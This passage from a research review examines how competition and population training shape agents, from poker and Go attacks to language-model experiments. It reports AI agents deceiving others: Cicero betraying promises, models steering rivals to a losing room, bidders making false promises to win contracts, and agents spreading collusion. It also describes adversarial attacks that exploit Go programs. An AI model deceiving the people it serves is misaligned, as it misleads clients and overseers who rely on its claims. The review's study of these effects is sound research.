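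| | Leduc, familiar | Leduc, unfamiliar | Kuhn, familiar | Kuhn, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaExploitem** | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| **The same agent without its memory** | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| **Equilibrium strategy** | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **Best possible** | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem gained a lot against weak players while giving up little against a strong one. It finished training close to breaking even against an equilibrium player. Murgoci and colleagues say it exploits unfamiliar opponents as well as familiar ones. The Leduc scores mostly support this, but in Kuhn poker it earned over 90% of the possible winnings from familiar opponents and only about half from unfamiliar ones.

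Memory clearly matters, since removing it cut the agent's winnings by at least half in every test. The role of the flawed opponents is less clear. An agent trained with the league alone earned about 0.5 against the familiar Leduc players, but it had no memory either. Another agent, trained with flawed opponents but without memory, did worse than AlphaExploitem. The researchers didn't report results for an agent with memory and no flawed opponents, which might have learned to exploit mistakes made by its own past versions.

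AlphaStar's exploiters were practice partners not intended for release, whereas PopRL and AlphaExploitem train the final agent itself to exploit weak players. Such exploitation is ordinary good play in rock-paper-scissors and poker, but a bargaining agent trained the same way could learn to recognise people who accept bad deals.

### Broken agreements and hidden roles

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and can make agreements that no rule enforces. In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied what happens when artificial agents break these agreements. Agents that could agree on joint plans outperformed agents that couldn't. But groups of these cooperating agents were vulnerable to "deviators", which made agreements and then chose whatever moves suited them best, for instance by assuming that their partner would keep its side.

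The researchers then added agents that punished anyone who broke an agreement with them. This greatly reduced the advantage of deviating and made mostly honest communication worthwhile. As with tit for tat, retaliation works because the same players meet again on later turns. The researchers designed the deviators to break agreements, so the experiment shows that betrayal can be advantageous in Diplomacy, but not that agents would learn it through competitive training.

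Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Meta described it as largely honest and had trained it to write messages that matched its planned moves. Peter Park and colleagues later collected examples of it misleading other players, including one in which it promised to protect one player while planning an attack with another. Cicero learned from human games as well as self-play, so its betrayals could come from imitating people, from self-play or from the incentives of the game. No published comparison separates these causes.

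Hidden-role games offer clearer evidence of deception. In The Resistance: Avalon, a few players are secretly spies who try to make the group's missions fail. In 2019, Jack Serrino and colleagues used self-play to train DeepRole, an agent that outperformed human players at the game. A spy who openly sabotaged every mission would soon be left off later ones, so concealing one's role is part of playing well, much as bluffing is in poker.

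### Racing drones that learned to avoid collisions

League training can also make agents less harmful to one another. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes small drones trained to race through gates at up to 22 metres per second. Three quarters of the time, the learner's opponents were its own past versions. Otherwise they came from a set of 20 fixed policies, some trained alone for pure speed and others trained in groups of four.

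The researchers compared training methods in 64,000 simulated four-drone races. League-trained drones completed more of the course than any others, with an average lap of 4.96 seconds. Drones trained only against their past versions completed about 80% of the course and averaged 5.06 seconds per lap. Drones trained alone were fastest, at 4.93 seconds, but crashed most, usually into other drones.

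In further tests, each policy raced against copies of itself. Across races with different numbers of drones, 23% of league-trained drones crashed, compared with 78% of those trained alone. Drones that had trained together in fixed groups avoided collisions with their usual partners almost perfectly, but completed only about 60% of the course against copies of themselves. They had learned to coordinate with particular partners rather than to avoid collisions in general.

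The league-trained drones also raced a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, they always finished, while the champion completed 53% of the course on average. When three drones raced him at once, they completed 92% and he completed 58%. A drone and the champion collided once. He crashed mostly because he took risks to catch up, whereas the drones kept similar safety margins whether ahead or behind. Geles and colleagues report that the drones learned both to block rivals and to yield when overtaking was unsafe.

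This caution came partly from the reward, which penalized collisions and flying too close to another drone. Reducing the penalty for closeness made the drones faster but more reckless. A crash also usually ended the race for both drones, so each did better by avoiding one. The league added practice with many kinds of opponent, including reckless ones.

The result could have been different if the developers had selected drones by race wins. The drones trained alone won the most races outright despite crashing so often, so copying winners would have favoured the most dangerous drones in the comparison.

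### Which cause explains which case

| Behaviour | Most useful comparison | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Bluffing in poker and Stratego** | The exact solution of Kuhn poker, and similar training in Hanabi | The game |
| **Hiding one's role in Avalon** | None, but the rules plainly reward it | The game |
| **Exploiting rock-paper-scissors bots** | The same learning algorithm with and without bots | The opponent pool |
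| **Exploiting weak poker players** | The same agent with and without memory | Memory, with an unknown contribution from the flawed opponents |
| **Avoiding collisions in races** | Past versions alone, or past versions and other policies | Penalties for collisions, strengthened by a varied opponent pool |
| **Cicero's broken promises** | None | Unknown |

None of these systems replaced weak agents with copies of strong ones. AlphaExploitem came closest, because its league kept only the highest-rated past versions as opponents. These cases are therefore good evidence about how opponents shape what an agent learns, but not about how copying strong agents affects deception.

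## Are population-trained agents harder to exploit?

Training against many different opponents can make an agent harder to exploit, but the most direct comparison with self-play covers only two small games. The larger populations needed dozens of times as much training. Agents trained by self-play alone are easier to exploit than their match results suggest. For example, researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with a strategy that loses to human amateurs.

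### Measuring exploitability with an attacker

In rock-paper-scissors, anyone can work out the best response to a known strategy. In Go or StarCraft nobody can, so researchers train an agent to approximate it. They freeze the agent they want to test, called the victim, and train an attacker to beat it. Because the victim no longer changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. If the attacker plays a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

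T_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_V(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where π_V(b | s) is the victim's probability of playing b, and T gives the rules of the original game. This is an ordinary single-player learning problem.

The attacker's score gives a lower bound on exploitability. Let u(A, V) be the average payoff of attacker A against victim V in a zero-sum game, and v the attacker's payoff in equilibrium. Since a best response earns at least as much as any other attacker,

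exploitability of V ≥ u(A, V) − v.

A successful attack therefore proves that the victim has a weakness, but an attacker can fail to find a weakness that exists. For example, the earlier rock-paper-scissors player that favours rock has an exploitability of 0.25, but an attacker that has only learned to play rock breaks even against it, which gives a bound of 0.

It helps to try several kinds of attack because the most successful one gives the best bound on exploitability. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two alternatives to the usual method. ISMCTS-BR combines learning with search to approximate a best response, while MADRID searches for situations that the victim handles badly, without training an attacker.

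Researchers also measure how much training an attack takes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether the victim makes losing mistakes that a human wouldn't, and whether it can avoid them by thinking for longer. Ratings from ordinary matches, such as AlphaStar's anonymous games, are a poor substitute because they don't show how well an agent does when the same opponent plays it repeatedly.

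### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Across all the games, the victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

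The attacking blocker never stood up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without any contact between them. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner:

| Blocker's share of wins | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blocker** | 47% | 78% |
| **Attacker** | 86% | At most 1% |

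When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but became almost unbeatable against the attacker. This is strong evidence that the attacker won by confusing the runner, not by obstructing it. A motionless blocker and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

Attackers had mixed results in sumo wrestling, where falling over means losing. One learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and its victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two humanoid victims, attackers did worse than normal opponents. They also did badly when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a simpler body gives the attacker fewer ways to confuse its victim, though four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

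Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's share of wins from 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the attacker lost its skill against a normal blocker. A runner trained against both did better, though the normal blocker's share of wins still rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then trained new attackers, which beat both runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original runner. The new attackers won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the extra training had at least forced them to make contact.

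The victims' original training included many past opponents, but this didn't protect them. All those opponents had learned to win by standing up and playing normally, so the runner had no practice against one that lay on the ground.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The robots were less skilled than humans, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits per move. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and a later version of the attacker could beat it even at 10 million.

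The attack exploits an error KataGo makes with groups of stones that form a ring. A player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Its developer has suggested that the network evaluates whether a group is safe by a local method that doesn't work for large rings.

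The attacker isn't good at Go in general. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. An expert on the team also learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

### How well Go defences work

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, initially starting only 0.08% of self-play games from them. Early progress was slow. A post in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One* shows the network's probability of choosing the correct move in one such position rising from 2% to 7.8% over three successive versions. KataGo eventually learned to defend well against the original attacker.

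Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated nine times between training a victim and training an attacker. The victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design had caused the mistake. All three defences failed, even with 65,536 visits per move:

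| Defence | Attacker's share of wins |
|---|---|
| **Added positions, December 2023 network** | 27% |
| **Added positions, May 2024 network** | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 78% |

The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The rows involve different attackers, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. For example, the May 2024 network had more practice with ring positions than the December one, but it also faced a newer attacker.

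The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, the final victim lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers. A new attacker with less than 5% of the victim's training won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. It took another attacker, with 26% of the victim's training, to win often against the longer searches.

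All the attackers from the nine rounds used the same basic plan, a ring, with differences in size, position and the stones inside. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the victims had trouble generalising from one to the next. An attack on the December 2023 network exploited a completely different mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became less effective when KataGo searched for longer.

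Since the transformer made the same mistake about rings, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. An agent whose only opponent has the same strength and reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose its errors. This is plausible, but they didn't train a Go program in a league, so they couldn't compare league training with self-play.

Human players have also beaten Go programs more recently. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026), a Chinese news article, reported a livestream in which the champion Ke Jie said that people could beat top programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves. He said this could work even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. He didn't name a version, so his remark is weak evidence about current programs.

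A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo 2–1, as reported in 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). That result is weak evidence about exploitability because Shin had a two-stone head start, which gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding complicated fights. KataGo has continued training since Tseng and colleagues' tests, so it is uncertain how much of the ring weakness remains.

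### Training against up to 80 opponents

Czempin and Gleave tested whether training against more varied opponents makes an agent harder to exploit. They trained an agent against n opponents, alternating between updating the agent and updating the opponents, with the other side frozen. The agent and each opponent trained for 25 million steps, so the total was n + 1 times the agent's own training. They then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. For each setting, they trained five agents from different random starting points and three attackers per agent.

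The experiments used two zero-sum games. In Laser Tag, players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, an aggressor tries to get close to a target and keep a defender away from it, but only the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target.

At first, attackers couldn't exploit self-play agents in Simple Push. The researchers then let the players send each other any of 50 signals that had no effect on movement or scoring. With these signals, attackers playing the defender earned almost twice as much as the normal defender. A perfect aggressor would ignore the signals, but self-play apparently hadn't taught the aggressors it trained to ignore them.

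| | Laser Tag | Simple Push |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents in training** | 20, 40, 60 or 80 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 |
| **Attacks on self-play agents** | Succeeded after fewer than 15 million steps on average | Very successful when the attacker played the defender |
| **Attacks on population-trained agents** | Took up to almost twice as many steps | Needed at least 25 million steps to succeed, and then won by little |
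| **Benefit of more opponents** | Generally increased, but by less at larger sizes | No clear benefit beyond two |
| **Largest training cost, compared with self-play** | 81 times | 17 times |

The results in Simple Push are encouraging because two opponents were enough, which took three times as much training as self-play. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game has only a few basic strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the population an agent needs would depend on how many different plans a game allows, not just on its size.

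In Laser Tag, the advantage of population training is less clear. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the attackers' average score peaked and then fell after about 20 million steps, so by the end the self-play agents looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave think training an attacker against a self-play agent may be less stable.

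If an attacker gets worse with further training, the weakness it found still remains, so a fair estimate of exploitability would use each attacker's best version rather than its last. The experiment shows that training with a population can delay the first successful attack, but not that it improves the agent's worst possible result. Some self-play agents also resisted attack well, so part of the benefit of population training may be more consistent results between training runs.

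Training against 80 opponents also multiplies the developer's training compute by 81, but only about doubles the attacker's. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile if the developer limits how often outsiders can play the agent. A developer with spare computing power may also have no better use for it, because further self-play often doesn't help once training has converged.

Copying, which this experiment left out, could weaken the protection, since it replaces some members with near-duplicates of others.

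### Finding opponents that add something new

Czempin and Gleave give two reasons why training against a population should make an agent harder to exploit. A new attacker learns much as the training opponents did, so it will probably resemble one of them. It may also be easier for an agent to learn a generally sound strategy than to memorise a separate answer to every opponent. Both reasons depend on the training opponents being varied. Opponents that differ only in their starting weights may all learn the same strategy and miss the one an attacker later uses.

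Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose opponents more deliberately. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with a few policies and record how each does against the others in a payoff table.
2. Find an equilibrium of the table, which gives a mixture of the existing policies.
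3. Train a new policy to be the best response to that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population and fill in its payoffs.
5. Return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting with a policy that always plays rock, the procedure finds the full equilibrium after adding two policies:

| Policies in the population | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Its average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
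| **Rock, paper** | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| **Rock, paper, scissors** | Each a third of the time | Any move | 0 |

Sampling past policies equally would be slower here. The best response to an equal mixture of rock and paper is paper again, so the second round would add nothing new. PSRO gives rock no weight once paper has beaten it, so it finds scissors immediately.

The last column is the mixture's exploitability if the best responses are exact, but neural networks usually learn only approximate ones. Suppose the policy that should have learned scissors stops training early and still plays paper half the time. It breaks even against rock and gains 0.5 a round against paper, so nothing in the population beats it. The equilibrium could then consist entirely of this policy, even though an outsider that always played scissors would gain 0.5 a round against it. If the next policy also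 stops training early, the weakness may remain after that policy is added.

PSRO also protects the mixture of policies from exploitation, but not each policy in it. In the example, a developer who kept only the newest policy would release an agent that always plays scissors.

Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) point out in *DiffFP* that limited training budgets fill populations with undertrained policies. Starting every new policy from scratch makes the problem worse, because each must relearn the basics of the game. Their method improves the best responses by using a diffusion model, which can represent several good actions in the same situation, whereas standard policies tend to settle on one. They report that it converges up to three times faster than standard reinforcement learning.

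Song and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they trained teams for full 11-a-side simulated football. Training each new policy from the previous one saved a lot of computing time but produced teams with similar styles of play, so they gave policies different rewards to vary the styles. Later they switched to a simplified version of AlphaStar's league, without league exploiters.

A more direct remedy is a diversity objective, which rewards a policy for differing from the rest of the population. But it is hard to decide which differences should count. A robot could earn the reward by waving its arms in a new way, without testing its opponent any better. In Go, small changes to a ring affected the victims but looked trivial to people, so human judgement isn't a reliable guide. Karthikeyan and Pant say that methods which encourage diversity often need more computing power and careful tuning,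 and that larger populations bring diminishing returns.

In games where players can gain by cooperating, even training with a perfect population might not make an agent safe with strangers. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because the best policy in a cooperative activity such as driving may itself be exploitable. A self-driving car that always stops for pedestrians lets anyone hold it up by stepping into the road. Training that rewarded the car only for getting past such people could teach it to drive dangerously. Czempin and Gleave describe how Sampo Kuutti and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid this problem by training driving policies against several hostile cars but also penalising them for departing too far from normal driving.

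## Do language-model agents turn deceptive under competition?

Competition can make language-model agents mislead others more often, mainly when whoever picks the winner cannot check their claims. But many models mislead before competition changes them, so it matters how each experiment measured its baseline and what changed afterwards. In some experiments agents rewrote their own instructions, in others researchers retrained a model, and only a few replaced losing agents with versions of successful ones.

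### Deception without selection

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where anyone who enters loses 1 point. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents together get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. Only one agent knows which room to avoid, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The informed agent receives no instruction to deceive.

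The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of runs, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. These figures use a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet, and Grok mostly kept quiet. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the death room to another agent. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. This gave the other agents a reason to ask for claims about the answer, though they still had no way to check them.

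In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce their moves before making them. When all five used the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, agents using Llama 4 Maverick announced expensive orders and then placed cheap ones, which left everyone better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced cheap orders and then placed expensive ones, and everyone earned less.

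Playing repeatedly often made agents more honest. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game but only 6% in the second, after it had seen the results. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements at first and later fewer than one in ten. GPT-5.2 became less honest in only one game, where everyone loses unless somebody volunteers to pay. All the agents could compare each announcement with the move that followed, so false announcements were easy to spot.

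### Bidding for a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents compete and then revise their own strategies. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly promise this, because one charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

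GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only the bidders' statements and is instructed to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements. GPT-4o also plays an auditor, which compares those statements with the bidders' true abilities and counts the falsehoods. The auditor cannot affect the client's choice, and the winner never has to deliver the work, so a bidder that wins by lying faces no penalty.

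After a session of bidding, one bidder reflects on the result and rewrites its instructions. Its weights stay the same. Ying and colleagues tried this with six models, both with explicit permission to deceive and with instructions that didn't mention deception. Each cell gives the figures before and after the revision:

| | Wins, deception allowed | Sessions with a falsehood, deception allowed | Wins, deception not mentioned | Sessions with a falsehood, deception not mentioned |
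|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Max** | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 4% → 24% | 92% → 94% | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% → 30% | 94% → 96% | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% |
| **GPT-5** | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% |
| **Grok 4** | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 6% → 46% | 94% → 98% | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% |

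The agents were already deceptive before the revision, telling at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions even without permission to deceive. With permission, Qwen's wins more than quadrupled, but its false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. The agents may have learned to tell more convincing lies or to write better proposals.

The share of turns containing a falsehood rose more clearly, from 70% to 82% for Qwen with permission. However, the starting figures come from sessions in which each bidder spoke only once, so the share of turns with a falsehood should equal the share of sessions with one, but for Qwen the paper reports 70% of turns and 94% of sessions.

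The starting win rates are even harder to explain. The client had to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. In the single-turn sessions, the starting rates that Ying and colleagues report never add up to more than 16%, though in the longer debates they add up to about 100%. A bidder facing an equal opponent should win about half the time, so Qwen's rise from 12% to 56% may be due more to a strange baseline than to anything the agent learned.

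The debates also show that a rival's questions are a poor substitute for a client who can check claims. Bidders could challenge each other over several turns, but at least 80% of sessions still contained a falsehood from each bidder, even when the bidders had no permission to deceive.

### Steering agents towards honesty

A smaller experiment tested Gemini, Kimi and Qwen in ten scenarios. All agents were allowed to deceive. One group reflected freely, another was advised to stay truthful because being caught lying would ruin their reputation, and a third was advised to win at all costs.

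Agents that reflected freely used falsehoods in up to 82% of their turns. Their written reflections suggest that this was deliberate, with Gemini explicitly choosing to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. The false statements alone could have been mistakes, so the reflections are better evidence of intent. They are weaker evidence that competition created the intent, because the agents had been told they could misrepresent themselves.

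Gemini won every contract when advised to be honest, while Kimi won 90% when advised to deceive. But the agents advised to be honest still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. With that advice, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that reflected freely. Ying and colleagues treat the higher number as a sign that honest agents need more elaborate rhetoric, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims only. Because both groups lied, the experiment can't show how well an honest bidder would do.

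Ying and colleagues also tested strategies from one scenario in nine new scenarios. Agents that hadn't revised their instructions won 11% to 22% of contracts. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after deceptive guidance, while Qwen won 67% after honesty guidance. They conclude that deception transfers more easily than honesty.

A simpler explanation is that a bidder can promise whatever the client wants in any scenario, while an honest pitch has to draw on the bidder's actual strengths, which change between scenarios. As long as nobody checks the promises, telling clients what they want to hear will transfer better. The 33-percentage-point gap also amounts to only three of the nine scenarios, though the researchers repeated their runs three times.

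### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a few agents using another strategy could not displace it. Their experiment doesn't test this, because one bidder revised its instructions once and no agent copied another. They never placed a few honest bidders in a population of deceptive ones to see whether honesty would spread.

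The test would need only the rate at which deceivers win against honest bidders. Suppose that every bidder is equally likely to have good or bad true abilities, and that the client always chooses one of two bidders. When two deceivers or two honest bidders meet, each wins half the time. Deception is therefore evolutionarily stable if a deceiver wins more than half its contests against honest bidders, and honesty is stable if the deceiver wins less than half.

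In this arena the number would probably be above half, since the client looks for explicit promises and cannot tell which ones are false. But that result would be specific to this client, which never learns from being misled. The robots that evolved to signal near food, by contrast, responded less to blue light as it became less informative. A client that remembered which promises had failed could make lying less profitable over time.

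Copying the winner of each contest would not encourage spite between the bidders, since the contest is zero-sum for them. But a false promise can leave the client, who is not competing, with a late or overpriced website, and neither bidder's score includes that loss.

### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition that changes a model's weights. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, they instructed the models to stay faithful to a source, such as a product description.

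The training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two messages from the same source.
2. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by GPT-4o mini, compared the messages and chose one. They didn't see the source.
3. The researchers trained the model to produce the majority's choice and discarded the other message.
4. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

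This is selection among messages rather than among agents. A false detail can spread if it makes a message more appealing, because the model learns to write more messages like it. With the second version of the method, the share of messages with each problem changed like this:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresentation in sales pitches** | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Invented figures in campaign statements** | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
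| **Invented figures in social media posts** | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The largest relative increase was 189%, for Qwen's posts, although more than 95% of them still contained no invented figures. Llama's posts became more accurate. The trained models won only slightly more often than before. Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement.

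Some of the increase in deception may not come from the audience's choices. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, or from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024, but its win rate barely changed. If false claims had spread because they won customers, the win rate should have risen too. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the increase comes from the extra training itself.

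They repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, described only by details such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average across both models and training methods. The rate of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average. The evidence is therefore stronger for sales than for elections, and the results depend on which simulated audience judges the messages.

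Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. But both groups saw only the two pitches being compared, so this doesn't show that people would reward falsehoods they could check. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might use outside knowledge to penalize invented claims.

### Copying agents that survive a market

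*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the copy step in population-based training. Each population had 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. In every round, all the agents answered the same arithmetic question and received 100 units of currency. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

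The researchers compared two markets. One fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. The other accepted any answer but charged 1 unit for each token, the small piece of text in which a model writes. They also ran a neutral version without payments, in which two random agents were replaced in each round. Every version ran ten times for 25 rounds:

| | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
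| **Fines for wrong answers** | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| **Charges for tokens** | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Each agent started with 1,000 units. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent writing 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote less survived longer but made more mistakes, because working through the arithmetic takes tokens. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

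In the neutral version, which had no selection, accuracy tended to rise, though not by a statistically significant amount. Random changes to the instructions therefore don't explain why accuracy fell to 10% with selection, but they may explain part of the rise to 94% in the market that fined mistakes.

No agent in this experiment knew how it was paid or whether its answers were right, so none could plan to cheat. The wrong answers were not deceptive in the stricter sense, but the customer still paid for them. Selection can thus produce agents that profit at a customer's expense without intending to, and searching their reasoning for deceptive plans would not reveal the problem.

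The two markets differ in both fines and token charges, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking answers. But the fines do show how strong an incentive checking can create. A right answer earned 100 units and a wrong one lost 400, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money.

### Passing on cooperation

Selection can also make language-model agents more cooperative. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a game in which a donor decides how much of its wealth to give away and the recipient gets twice that amount. No pair met twice. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. This continued for ten generations.

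Generosity is risky under this rule because a gift enriches a rival for one of the six places. It can last only if others give more to agents that have been generous. Donors therefore saw a true record of what the recipient had last given, along with earlier gifts by the recipient's previous partners, so agents couldn't lie about their own past.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those runs, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their wealth on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two runs. This suggests that cooperation grows only if agents are generous enough early on, but five runs are too few to locate a threshold. With GPT-4o, average wealth declined in all five runs.

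The reliable record seems to have mattered, since cooperation among Claude agents grew less when Vallinder and Hughes shortened it to a single past gift. But selection may not have caused all of the growth in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The two models may simply have altered the strategies in different directions, which a neutral version like the one in the arithmetic market could have tested.

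The researchers also let donors spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Claude agents almost never did this, and their populations became somewhat richer than before. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Giving agents a way to punish cheats therefore doesn't guarantee they will use it well.

### Imitating successful peers

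Behaviour can also spread while every agent stays in the population. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) showed eight agents what all of them had done and earned in earlier rounds, then had each decide again whether to "collude". The researchers had trained some of the agents against colluding.

When collusion needed two or four participants to succeed, it spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. In one group of these trained agents, five of eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Agents that had at first played safe mentioned the earlier success when explaining why they joined. When collusion needed six or eight participants, early attempts failed and most agents gave up.

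This is good evidence that agents imitate what has worked for others, but "collusion" is a misleading name for what they did. In the example the paper prints, colluding means investing in a shared pool. If at least four agents invest, every agent's capital grows by 20%, even if they kept their money. If fewer than four invest, the investors lose 20%. Successful investors harm and deceive nobody, so the experiment is closer to a test of cooperation than of exploitation.

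In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, agents without rivals could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone or pay more to use a programming tool. After five rounds of easy problems that rewarded reasoning alone, one trained model's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 45%. Recent rewards can therefore weaken trained habits even without competition, which is another reason for tests of whether competition makes agents deceptive to include a comparison group without rivals.

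### When others can check

Deception seems less useful when others can catch it. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2 agents play 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which crewmates try to finish tasks while hidden impostors kill them. After somebody finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. A false alibi can fail if another player was in the room.

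An automatic classifier labelled 91.2% of deceptive statements as equivocation, which means being vague rather than stating a falsehood. It labelled only 2.2% as outright lies. No type of deception reliably predicted which side won. Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, but those games probably also gave them more chances to speak.

These results are weak evidence against the idea that deception always helps. The classifier had no category for honest statements, so it may have counted ordinary vague talk as equivocation. The agents also never revised their strategies or copied successful players. A better deceiver might have won more often, and selection might then have favoured it.

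The experiments with some form of learning or selection fit a similar pattern:

| | What changed | What decided success | Could it check claims? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
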